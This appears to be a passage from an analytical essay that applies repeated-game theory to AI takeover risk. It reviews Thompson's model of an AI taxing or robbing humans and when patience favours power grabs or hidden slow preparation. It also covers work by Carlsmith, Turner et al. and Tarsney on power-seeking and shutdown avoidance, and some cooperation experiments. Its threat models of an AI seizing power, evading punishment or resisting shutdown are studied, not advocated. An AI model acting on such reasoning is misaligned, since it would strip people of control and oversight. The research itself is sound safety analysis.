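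A sanction can restrain even a fully myopic AI if it arrives in the same round. But it has to stop or reverse the theft, because people who would never deal with the AI again would gain nothing from spending resources to hurt it afterwards. Thompson also expects people to tolerate small thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

He then makes the AI immune to sanctions but gives it equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. The game now repeats forever, and in each round the AI can trade, steal everything, or "skim" a smaller share. People can stay or move their production to a rival's area. They follow a grim trigger strategy, leaving for good after a single full theft. The AI never trades, because it gets more by skimming. If it is patient enough, it skims and people stay. Otherwise it steals everything once and gets only a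 little afterwards.

People's threat to leave is credible if the rival would take less from them than the local AI takes by stealing. Moving costs nothing extra in Thompson's calculation, so their patience doesn't matter. If moving were expensive, short-sighted people might stay, and an AI that knew this could rob them every year, like the raider whose victims were too impatient to retaliate.

### Taxing or stealing

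Thompson then supposes that people can no longer restrain the AI, either because there is only one dominant AI or because the rivals collude. The AI chooses between trading, taxing and stealing. A tax leaves people enough zinc to make further production worthwhile. Theft takes everything, and the AI's takings then fall permanently because people have lost either the incentive or the means to produce.

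Suppose theft brings the AI 10 points now and 1 point in every later year, while taxing brings 4 points every year. Taxing for ever is at least as good as stealing when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + δ/(1 − δ).

This is the same comparison as for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, with the tax in place of mutual cooperation, so

required patience = (theft now − tax) / (theft now − yearly takings after theft),

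which here is 6/9, or about 0.67.

| Discount factor | Tax every year | Steal everything now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 10.25 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 |

The formula also gives how patient an AI must be to skim rather than steal when people can flee. With a single AI, however, nobody has to carry out a threat. If the AI steals, it loses income because it depended on people's work, much as the wolves would lose rodents if they ate the young baboons.

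Stealing is self-defeating for an AI with δ = 0.9, because it gives up a stream it values at 40 for one it values at 19. An AI with δ = 0.2 serves its aims about twice as well by stealing as by taxing, even though stealing ruins everyone else and leaves the AI poor in every later year.

Even if the AI is perfectly patient, the best outcome people can expect is to be taxed. The AI never trades in this setting because it has no need to pay, and by Olson's reasoning it would set whatever tax brought in the most. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, suggesting that a patient owner would feed, educate and give medical care to enslaved people if this raised their output. He sees this as a protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it is a very weak one. The example shows that an outcome can suit the AI's long-run aims perfectly and still be terrible for people.

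Some researchers suggest giving AI systems short time horizons, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that a powerful short-sighted AI would steal where a patient one would tax. That is a reasonable worry about an AI that already dominates, but the researchers want to keep AI from becoming dominant.

### One chance to take

Thompson's hardest case is an AI that has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many other AIs are after the same zinc, and so has no reason to leave anything for later. He borrows his solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in nineteenth-century west central Africa. Caravans of middlemen, often 70 or 80 strong and better armed than the villages, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. The villagers could not easily move away, and refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed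 them would not stop it from robbing them again.

So the villagers kept very little in stock. A caravan that wanted a lot of ivory had to pay in advance and wait months or years for the tusks. It couldn't steal ivory that nobody had collected yet. It usually couldn't take back its payment either, because villagers preferred to be paid in goods they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco.

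In Thompson's version, people move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them isn't worth the trouble, so the AI can ignore them or pay now for zinc they promise to produce later. They keep the promise because otherwise the AI will return and take what little they have.

The AI pays in advance, so people don't have to trust it to pay later, but it has to be willing to wait for its return. Suppose trade is worth 5 points to the AI, and ignoring people to do something else is worth 2. By Thompson's condition, the AI pays in advance if its discount factor over the waiting period is at least 2/5.

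That figure is too low. Thompson discounts the AI's whole net gain, but the AI makes its payment at the start, when it counts in full. If the 5 points consist of zinc worth 8 minus a payment of 3, the AI pays only if

8δ − 3 ≥ 2,

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.625. If the zinc takes five years to arrive, that means about 0.91 per year. A fully myopic AI never pays. It leaves people alone at subsistence, which is still much better for them than losing a full stock of goods.

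Payment in advance also protects only what people have not yet produced. Leeson explains that it worked badly against caravans looking for slaves, because the people they wanted already existed. Historical sources rarely mention credit in the first half of the century but often mention it in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important than slaves.

An AI that wanted land, power stations or computer chips would be in the slavers' position. Suppose people's existing assets are worth 4 points to it. Robbing people is now better than ignoring them, so the AI must compare 4 points from robbery with a discounted 5 from trade. If we discount the whole gain from trade, as Leeson and Thompson do, the required patience rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If the assets were worth more than 5 points, no amount of patience would be enough.

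Other thieves could also take the goods an AI had paid for. Leeson thinks caravans seldom stole goods that villagers had gathered for someone else, partly because the thieves would have had to know exactly when the goods were ready. Rival superintelligences might easily find that out. The AI that had paid would want to protect its suppliers, as the caravans did, but might not be strong enough.

### Whether one safeguard is enough

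Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained theft, can occur only if people have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI is myopic. He argues that any one of the three opposite conditions, if strong enough, will stop the AI from confiscating everything, but his own cases are less reassuring.

| Setting | Fully myopic AI | Very patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, immediate sanctions | Buys | Buys |
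| Rivals to flee to | Steals everything once, and people leave | Skims |
| No sanctions and no exit | Steals everything | Taxes |
| One chance to take | Ignores people living at subsistence | Pays in advance |

Exit alone is not enough to prevent theft, because people leave only after it happens. A fully myopic AI doesn't care that they will leave, so it takes everything it can in the first round. Exit then limits how long people suffer, provided they survive the theft and find a more patient AI elsewhere. Immediate sanctions restrain the AI whatever its discount factor. When sanctions are impossible, Thompson's case for restraint depends heavily on the AI being patient.

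### Does a long life make an AI patient?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be quite patient. He argues that a digital system, unlike a human, has no natural lifespan, because people or the system itself can back it up. Most of its existence lies in the future, so it must weigh future outcomes far more heavily than a human would.

But an AI that could last a long time might still give little weight to later years. Suppose an AI gives next year 0.2 times the weight of this year and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until then. Its effective discount factor is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Perfect backups would raise this only to 0.2, far below the 0.67 at which it would tax rather than steal. An AI whose objective covered only the current day's work would give no weight to the next day, even if it could run for a thousand years.

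An agent can also care about a future it won't live to see. Olson points out that a king who wants his heirs to succeed him has a longer horizon than one who doesn't. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals might likewise plan far beyond its own replacement.

An AI is less patient if it expects to be replaced by a successor with different goals, however long it could otherwise run. For example, if it gives next year a weight of 0.9 but sees a 30 per cent chance that its developer will replace it by then, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is just low enough for it to steal.

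Human autocrats face a similar danger. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) examined coups from 1948 to 1982. They put the probability of a coup attempt at 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth. They argue that the prospect of a coup affects an autocrat's incentives more than that of natural death, since even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five more years.

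They also found that property and contract rights tended to be more secure under autocrats who had ruled for longer. The association was in the expected direction on all six of their measures and statistically significant on three. This is fairly good evidence for Olson's view that rulers who expect to stay have more reason to protect what they tax. But the rulers were all human and probably all cared somewhat about their own futures, so the study doesn't show that an AI would care about the future just because it expected to survive.

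The risk of replacement matters less for an AI that nobody can remove. Thompson could fairly say that such a system would have little reason to discount later years for being uncertain. It might still discount them because its objective gives them little weight.

### When people's resources are worth more than their work

The model also assumes that the AI gets more from people's continued work than it could by using their resources itself. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that an AI with more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering, would do better to leave producing zinc to people.

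But people also use land, energy and materials, and an AI that taxes them has to leave them enough of these to live and work. It would do so only while the taxes brought in more than it could get by using those resources in other ways.

The yearly takings after theft in the formula should therefore include whatever the AI can earn from the resources it seized. If theft still brings 10 points at once and the tax brings 4 a year, the required patience rises quickly as those earnings grow.

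| Yearly income after the theft | Required patience |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

If the seized land and energy would bring in 6 points a year, theft is better both now and later, and the AI steals however patient it is. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because human miners could be the cheapest way to produce zinc and still use energy that would earn more in a data centre. A patient AI would also be more willing to spend years building machines to replace the miners.

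Olson's own article gives an example of people not worth exploiting. He writes that hunter-gatherer tribes had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. The tribes could leave their neighbours alone, which an AI that needed the neighbours' land could not do.

Thompson discusses an AI that has no use for human output. He expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might harm people by accident, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more to prevent worse harm. But they would need to own something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

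A ruler may also want things other than output. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and doubts that Stalin and Mao fit this description. Olson himself says that autocrats do most of their harm through their desire for military power, prestige and territory. If an AI valued safety from human interference at 21 points, and theft secured that safety at once, its gain from theft would rise from 10 points to 31. The required patience would then be 0.9, even if people's work was as valuable as before.

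### Bargaining with a far stronger party

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from *If Anyone Builds It* by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against relying on a deal with a future superintelligence. The essay imagines an AI that people can still shut down. They let it become superintelligent in exchange for its promise to spend part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Once it is superintelligent, they can't punish it for breaking its word, and it probably won't value promises for their own sake.

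The researchers add that even if the AI could bind itself, people could not verify its promise. The AI might be lying, or it might be mistaken about what it would want once it became more intelligent. In principle, agents that can inspect each other's reasoning can do better. The researchers designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return, and two FairBots do cooperate. But people don't understand AI systems well enough to check them in this way.

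Part of this objection does not apply to Thompson's model. In the model, an AI that taxes people does so because it benefits, so they don't need to trust it to keep a promise. They would still have to know in advance that it was patient and that their work would remain valuable to it, and neither would be easy to verify.

Thompson also keeps the payoffs the same in every round. In reality, the AI's machines might improve until people's land was worth more to it than their taxes. Even a patient AI would then have reason to end the arrangement, and people would have no way to resist. The essay compares this to European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist and the game had, for the Europeans, reached its last round.

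Thompson suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Olson explains why such a commitment would be hard to make. A ruler who can overrule every judge cannot make an enforceable promise, and his subjects know that he might someday take a short-term view, so they invest less even if he intends to keep his word.

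The essay allows that weaker AIs may keep their deals. People can still punish a weaker AI that breaks one, as in Thompson's simplest case. They would take a much greater risk by letting an AI become too powerful to punish, expecting it to find taxing them more profitable than robbing them.

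## When valuing the future makes seizing power more attractive

A patient agent gives more weight to everything that follows a power grab, including both the punishment and the rewards of winning. Caring about the future can therefore be a reason to seize power if the grab might leave nobody able to punish the agent, or if the losses come first and the rewards come later.

### Grabs that may remove the punisher

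Suppose again that steady cooperation pays 3 per round and a grab pays 5 at once. This time the grab also has a chance q of removing the other side for good, after which the agent takes 5 in every round. If the other side survives, it defects for ever and the agent gets 1 per round. The agent can then expect an average of

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good as grabbing when

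3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ(1 − q), so the required patience is

δ* = 1/(2(1 − q)).

| Chance of removing the punisher | Average payoff in later rounds | Required patience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | 3 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

At q = 0.5, the agent expects the same payoff in later rounds whether it grabs power or cooperates, so the only difference is the 2 points it gains now by grabbing. At higher values of q, it also expects more in later rounds if it grabs, which matters most to patient agents. With q = 0.75, grabbing beats cooperating by 2.25 points at δ = 0.2 and by 11 points at δ = 0.9.

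The rebel in the discussion of Hobbes, who had δ = 0.9, would do better by rebelling if his chance of taking the throne for good rose from 10 per cent to more than about 44 per cent. A rebel with δ = 0.6 would need a chance of only about 17 per cent. A ruler is therefore still safer with patient enemies when their odds are poor, but not once their odds are about even.

A ruler can lower those odds by having more than one possible punisher. Suppose a grab has a 60 per cent chance of removing any one guardian. With a single guardian, no amount of patience would restrain the agent. If there are two guardians who survive independently of each other, and either can carry out the whole punishment alone, the chance of removing both is 36 per cent and the required patience is 0.78.

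### Attempts that pay only later

Some ways of seizing power cost a lot before they bring in anything. A general may spend years placing loyal officers, and a company may sell at a loss until its competitors close. Suppose an attempt pays 0 in the present round. From the next round on it pays 5 per round with a chance of 0.75, and 1 per round otherwise, for an average of 4. The attempt is worth 4δ/(1 − δ), and steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). The attempt is better only if

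4δ > 3, or δ > 0.75.

The table compares it with the ordinary quick grab, which the punisher always survives.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Quick grab | Slow attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 36 |

An agent that could take a quick gain or slowly invest in gaining control will cooperate instead only if its discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.75. Making an impatient agent more patient can therefore lead it to cooperate, but increasing its patience further can lead it to invest in seizing power.

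The slow attempt would be self-defeating for an agent with δ = 0.2, since it would give up a payoff worth 3.75 for one worth 1. With δ = 0.9, the attempt is a good bet, although it fails one time in four. Failure leaves the agent with payoffs of 0, 1, 1, …, which are worth 9 instead of 30. The attempt was still the agent's best option when it chose, though someone who sees only the failure may call it self-defeating.

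Preparation can also require only a small sacrifice if the agent hides it and keeps most of the benefits of cooperation. Suppose the agent gets 2 per round instead of 3 for k rounds, and then averages 4 per round. The plan is worthwhile when δᵏ > 0.5, which for ten rounds of preparation requires a discount factor above 0.93.

Suppose an agent counts the next H rounds equally and ignores everything after them, instead of discounting gradually. It gets a total of 4(H − 1) from the original slow attempt and 3H from cooperation, so it makes the attempt only if H is more than 4. A minister with three rounds left in office therefore has no reason to begin, although he may still steal from the treasury on his last day.

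These calculations assume that the other side doesn't react to the preparations, but a slow attempt gives it time to react. If it watches for preparations and stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the average later payoff falls to 2.5. That is less than the payoff from cooperation, so no agent would try, however patient.

Thompson's patient superintelligence taxed people instead of robbing them, but it was already in power. The same patience could have led it to spend years working to gain that power.

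### How long a horizon power-seeking needs

Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon among the motivations an AI would need before trying to take over. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why it matters. Long-term objectives give an AI more time to gain power and use it. They can also justify steps that put it at a disadvantage at first, such as behaving well so that people will deploy it. Myopic planners have less time to gain and use power, and less reason to try. Carlsmith adds that they are more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished using it, whereas an AI with long-term aims would want to keep it.

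In a later essay, Carlsmith explains that the horizon must be long enough for the AI both to gain the power and to use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but not have time to do it. The horizon it needs therefore depends on how fast it can act. The slow attempt above requires a horizon of more than four rounds. If a round lasts a month, an AI that looks ahead one week will not try, but one week becomes long enough if the AI can do a month's preparation in a day. Carlsmith also warned in his 2022 report that how short a horizon must be to be safe can change with what an AI can do in that time.

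It isn't clear how far ahead AI systems will look. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimize over unlimited time, and many useful tasks are short. But companies will want help with aims such as growing over the next five years. Training can also produce long horizons by accident. For example, an AI that learns to avoid harm might come to care about harm in the distant future, and training on tasks with many steps may favour systems that plan ahead. However, Carlsmith suggests that short-sightedness may be easier to instil and check than more detailed values, because it is a coarser property.

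He also thinks that AI systems with short horizons could help guard more dangerous ones, for instance by looking for hidden weaknesses in code. A fully myopic guard would have no reason to join a slow conspiracy, since its share would come too late to matter to it, but it might still accept an immediate bribe.

A long horizon makes power-seeking possible but not necessarily worthwhile. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's best way of seizing power is better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she has to leave her old life and go on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she likes her job.

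If failure in the slow attempt means permanent shutdown, worth 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises only from 0.75 to 0.8, because failure is fairly unlikely. If peaceful cooperation is worth 4 instead of 3, the attempt is not worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. At these odds, improving the alternative restrains patient agents more than making failure worse. This framework accounts for other people through the chances of success and failure, but Carlsmith does not work out how they would change their plans in response to the AI's.

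### What patience does for most goals

So far, the agent's payoffs have been known. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what agents would do if we knew almost nothing about their goals. In the model, an agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for moving that maximizes the total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues count how many ways of assigning the same rewards to different states would make one action better than another. They measure the power a state gives an agent by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

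A small example shows where the discount factor comes in. An AI can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on. If it stays on, it spends one round in a waiting state and then settles in whichever of nine other states it likes best. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The waiting state is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the nine is worth 0.9. Because the reward for shutdown is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that staying on is better works out as

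0.5(1 − δ) + 0.9δ.

| Discount factor | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| Close to 1 | 90% |

At δ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so having nine options afterwards is useless to it. Turner and colleagues point this out about their own example. The more the agent values later rounds, the more likely it is to want those options.

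One of Turner and colleagues' theorems on keeping options open holds at every discount factor, though at δ = 0 it allows a tie. It applies only when the part of the environment with more options contains an exact copy of the part with fewer, a condition they acknowledge is hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorems are for δ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. Optimal policies then tend to avoid ending up in any one state, including shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

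They leave to later work the question of whether most goals also favour these actions at discount factors just below 1. They also show that the action that brings more power is not always the better one. In one small environment with random rewards and δ = 1, it is optimal only a third of the time.

The AI is the only agent in the model that makes choices. People who might switch it off are a fixed part of its environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when δ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Under their theorems, a patient agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. If people would shut it down for trying to seize power and otherwise leave it running, that is a reason to cooperate. If it could disable the people who control the switch, the same motive could lead it to attack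 them.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo added a second agent to this kind of model in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They simulated a "human" and an "AI" with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells, and calculated how much power each had in every combination of positions. They then measured the correlation between the human's power and the AI's. A negative correlation means that positions that give the AI more power tend to give the human less.

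| | Both agents at δ = 0.1 | Both agents at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents block each other's way | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents could pass through each other, the far-sighted pair had less strongly opposed interests than the short-sighted pair. But blocking made the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because neither wanted to be right next to the other, and made the far-sighted agents' interests more opposed, because the AI now had most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above δ = 0.9, though they didn't publish the data.

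In an earlier, single-agent part of the study, Harris found that a short-sighted agent had about equal power at every junction, while a far-sighted agent's power was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Several far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few cells, though Harris called this only a hint. In a comment on that post, Harris noted that the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor to trap the human, which would limit its movements. The AI preferred to keep its options open, but valued being able to trap the human if that became useful.

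The study illustrates well how a longer horizon can make control over someone else valuable, but it doesn't test whether the threat of punishment would restrain a patient AI. The human learned its behaviour alone in the maze and never changed it, and the AI then learned the best response to that behaviour. Because the human couldn't retaliate, bargain or learn from experience, valuing the future gave the AI no reason to hold back. The two pairs of agents also had equally opposed interests when blocking was possible, so the results don't show that far-sighted agents are generally in greater conflict.

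### Near-absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick an option that keeps everything it could already do and adds something new. If the option widens its range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it, and will run at least a small risk to get it.

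Real choices rarely look like this, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore thinks the general usefulness of power may often be little help in predicting what an agent will do. He makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He expects much weaker predictions in a world with many strong parties, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous.

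This fits the formula for power grabs that may remove the punisher. An agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power has a high q, and patience will not deter it. When there are many strong parties, q is low because some of them are likely to survive and respond.

Tarsney's model has no discount factor. Its agents care about final outcomes, so a delay matters to them only if it is part of the outcome. When considering the slow attempt, they would compare an average of 4 with 3 and ignore the round of preparation, as extremely patient agents would. The model therefore has few implications for myopic agents.

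Tarsney's analysis includes other people only through the possibilities they leave open, and it does not settle whether an agent that seeks power must take it from someone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and won't give way, he thinks power has to come at least partly at others' expense. He also leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off, as deterrence is meant to ensure.

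### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The first is that resisting shutdown is different from seeking control over people. An AI that resists shutdown would be harder to stop if it tried to take over, but this doesn't show that it would try.

Another objection is about how states are counted. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it might count sheep. If shutdown in the example above offered 99 ways of counting sheep, each with its own random reward, an agent with δ close to 1 would prefer shutdown about 92 per cent of the time. If real AI systems would behave like this, people could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because they value all the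 ways of counting sheep about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

Thorstad's last objection is that AI systems don't get their goals at random in training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many ways to harm her, so most ways of shuffling his values among the possible outcomes would make him prefer one of them. But that doesn't mean he was ever likely to have such values. He thinks a capable AI with reasonably good training could be just as unlikely to end up with them.

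These are strong objections to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting possible goals. They do not depend on how patient the AI is or affect the calculation for the slow attempt, which starts from known payoffs. But they do raise the question of where the 5 points for success come from. If an agent disliked ruling over others as much as losing 2 points per round, success would be worth only 3. The average later payoff would fall to 2.5, and no amount of patience would make the attempt worthwhile. Being more patient would also make such an agent give more weight to the years of rule it would dislike.

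### When both sides care about the future

In all these models, at most one side plans in response to the other. When both sides do, patience can cause conflict even between parties that would gain from cooperating.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually have to agree on the terms of a deal first and then keep each other from breaking it. A long shadow of the future helps with enforcement, for the reasons given in earlier sections. But the longer a deal will last, the more its exact terms matter, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

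For example, two states can choose between a treaty that pays the first 4 per round and the second 2, and one that reverses these payoffs. Until they agree, each gets 1. A state that breaks the treaty gets 5 once and then 1 for ever. The state with the smaller share will keep the treaty only if its discount factor is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Before signing, it could instead hold out for k rounds in the belief that its rival will then give way. Waiting is better than accepting 2 at once when

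(1 − δᵏ) + 4δᵏ > 2, or δᵏ > 1/3.

| Discount factor | Would it keep a treaty that pays it 2? | Longest it would hold out for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | It would not hold out |
| 0.75 | Yes, barely | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | Yes | 10 rounds |
| 0.99 | Yes | 109 rounds |

Any state patient enough to keep the worse treaty is also patient enough to spend at least three rounds trying to avoid it. If two states with δ = 0.9 both hold out for ten rounds, each loses at least 6.5 points compared with signing the same treaty at the start. Fearon suggests that such bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did. He also points out that international institutions can make agreement harder by leading states to expect that the terms will matter for a long time.

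The states in Fearon's model delay agreement but don't eliminate each other. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model conflict over time and find that conflict becomes more wasteful as the parties value the future more. A simple arms race shows how this can happen. Suppose a weapon raises a side's chance of permanent control by 10 percentage points, and a side gets 5 points per round with control and 1 without it. The weapon adds 0.4 points to the side's average payoff in every later round. This is worth 0.1 points in total at δ = 0.2 and 3.6 points at δ = 0.9, so a patient side will pay far more for the weapon. If both sides buy one and the weapons cancel out, both have wasted the money.

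Skaperdas and Syropoulos also find more waste when resources can grow faster. Growth makes peace more valuable to a patient AI that trades with humans, but it can also make control more valuable. Whether growth favours peace depends on which value rises faster, and a patient agent will respond more strongly to either increase.

Patience can even make the likely victim attack first. Suppose a country expects its neighbour to become too strong to resist next round and to hold it to 1 per round from then on. If it keeps the peace, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round. If it attacks now, it gets 0 this round and then has an even chance of 5 or 1 per round, for an average of 3. Attacking is better when

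3δ/(1 − δ) > 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ > 0.6. At δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 27 and waiting is worth 12. At δ = 0.2, attacking is worth only 0.75 and waiting is worth 3.25, so a short-sighted country enjoys its last peaceful round.

The same attack would never be worthwhile if the country expected to keep getting 3 per round. The country would attack only because it believes its neighbour will use its new strength against it. The neighbour could remove that motive by giving up the means to do this, but only while it was still weak enough for others to hold it to the agreement.

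## How people and language models respond when the future shrinks

Experimenters can't easily change how much people care about the future, but they can change the chance that a game continues. For a player who wants to maximize total winnings, that chance acts as the discount factor, so the threat of punishment should restrain the player only if that chance is at least δ*, the required patience. Economists have tested this prediction on people since the 1970s, and researchers now run the same games with language models.

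### Dice against fixed lengths

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, which the students knew in advance. No student played more than one game with the same partner.

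The fixed-length sessions rule out the simpler explanation that people cooperate more in longer games just because the games are longer, even if they aren't thinking about retaliation. A dice game with an expected length of four rounds differs from a fixed game of four rounds only in having no known last round.

| Expected number of rounds | Cooperation with a random ending | Cooperation with a known ending |
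|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

These rates leave out the first three games of each treatment, when students were still learning. In the first round of the four-round games, 46 per cent of students cooperated if the ending was random and 35 per cent if they knew when the game would end. In the fourth round, the rates were 35 and 11 per cent. Students who knew that nobody could punish them any more cooperated at almost the same rate as students in a one-round game.

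Dal Bó also tested the threshold by using two sets of payoffs. With T, R, P and S at 100, 65, 35 and 10, the required patience is 35/65, or about 0.54. With R raised to 75 and P to 45, it is 25/55, or about 0.45. At a continuation chance of 1/2, which lies between the two thresholds, both partners cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second.

The gap between the two sets was widest where the theory predicts, which is good evidence that people respond to the threshold and not only to the size of the temptation. If the only cause were the smaller gain from a grab in the second set, 25 points instead of 35, that set should also have produced more mutual cooperation in one-round games, but it did not. At a continuation chance of 3/4, which is past both thresholds, the rates were 21 and 26 per cent.

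### Why passing the threshold is not enough

Even with the more favourable payoffs, the students rarely managed to cooperate with each other. To see whether this was typical, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The data cover 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a repeated game, depending on how many such games they had started.

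| Repeated game | δ below δ* | δ at or above δ* |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

With practice, most people stop cooperating where punishment can't make cooperation worthwhile. In an earlier experiment by the same two economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and cooperation below δ* fell to low levels. But above δ*, about half of the people in the pooled data still defected in the first round, and practice hardly changed that. So δ* is a good guide to when cooperation will fail, but not to when it will succeed.

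One reason is that δ* assumes a partner who is certain to cooperate until someone defects. Real players have doubts, and a player who cooperates alone gets S, the payoff that drops out of the formula for δ*. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, playing grim trigger is worth 3/(1 − δ) against the first partner and δ/(1 − δ) against the second. Defecting throughout is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) and 1/(1 − δ). Adding up each pair and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

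3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ,

so the agent cooperates only if δ is at least 0.6. Game theorists say that cooperation is then risk dominant. More patient agents can tolerate more doubt.

| Discount factor | Lowest chance of a cooperative partner at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

One treatment in the survey shows how much S can matter. On the payoff scale used here, T, R and P were 5, 3 and 1, but S was −15. Very few people cooperated, even though the continuation chance was 0.75, well above the required patience of 0.5. With so much to lose from a defecting partner, a player who thought their partner equally likely to cooperate or defect would need a discount factor of 0.9 to cooperate.

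Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the seventh game, 56 per cent of people cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 per cent where it wasn't. In one treatment that met this stricter condition, only about a third cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes common only when it is the better choice even for players who seriously doubt their partners. So a general whose patience barely exceeds δ* would be deterred if he were sure the other side would keep the peace, but may seize the treasury because he isn't.

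Past experience can create these doubts. In Dal Bó's experiment, when the chance of another round was 1/2, students cooperated in 38 per cent of their choices if they had just played the longer dice games, but in only 15 per cent if they had just played one-round games. Both groups had the same chance of another round, so the difference probably came from what they had learned to expect from other players.

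Inexperience also explains why the first experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, found that the chance of continuing made little difference to cooperation. Their subjects played only one repeated game per treatment. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the pooled data that raising the chance of continuing from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds 14 percentage points to cooperation in people's first repeated game and 61 points in their fifteenth.

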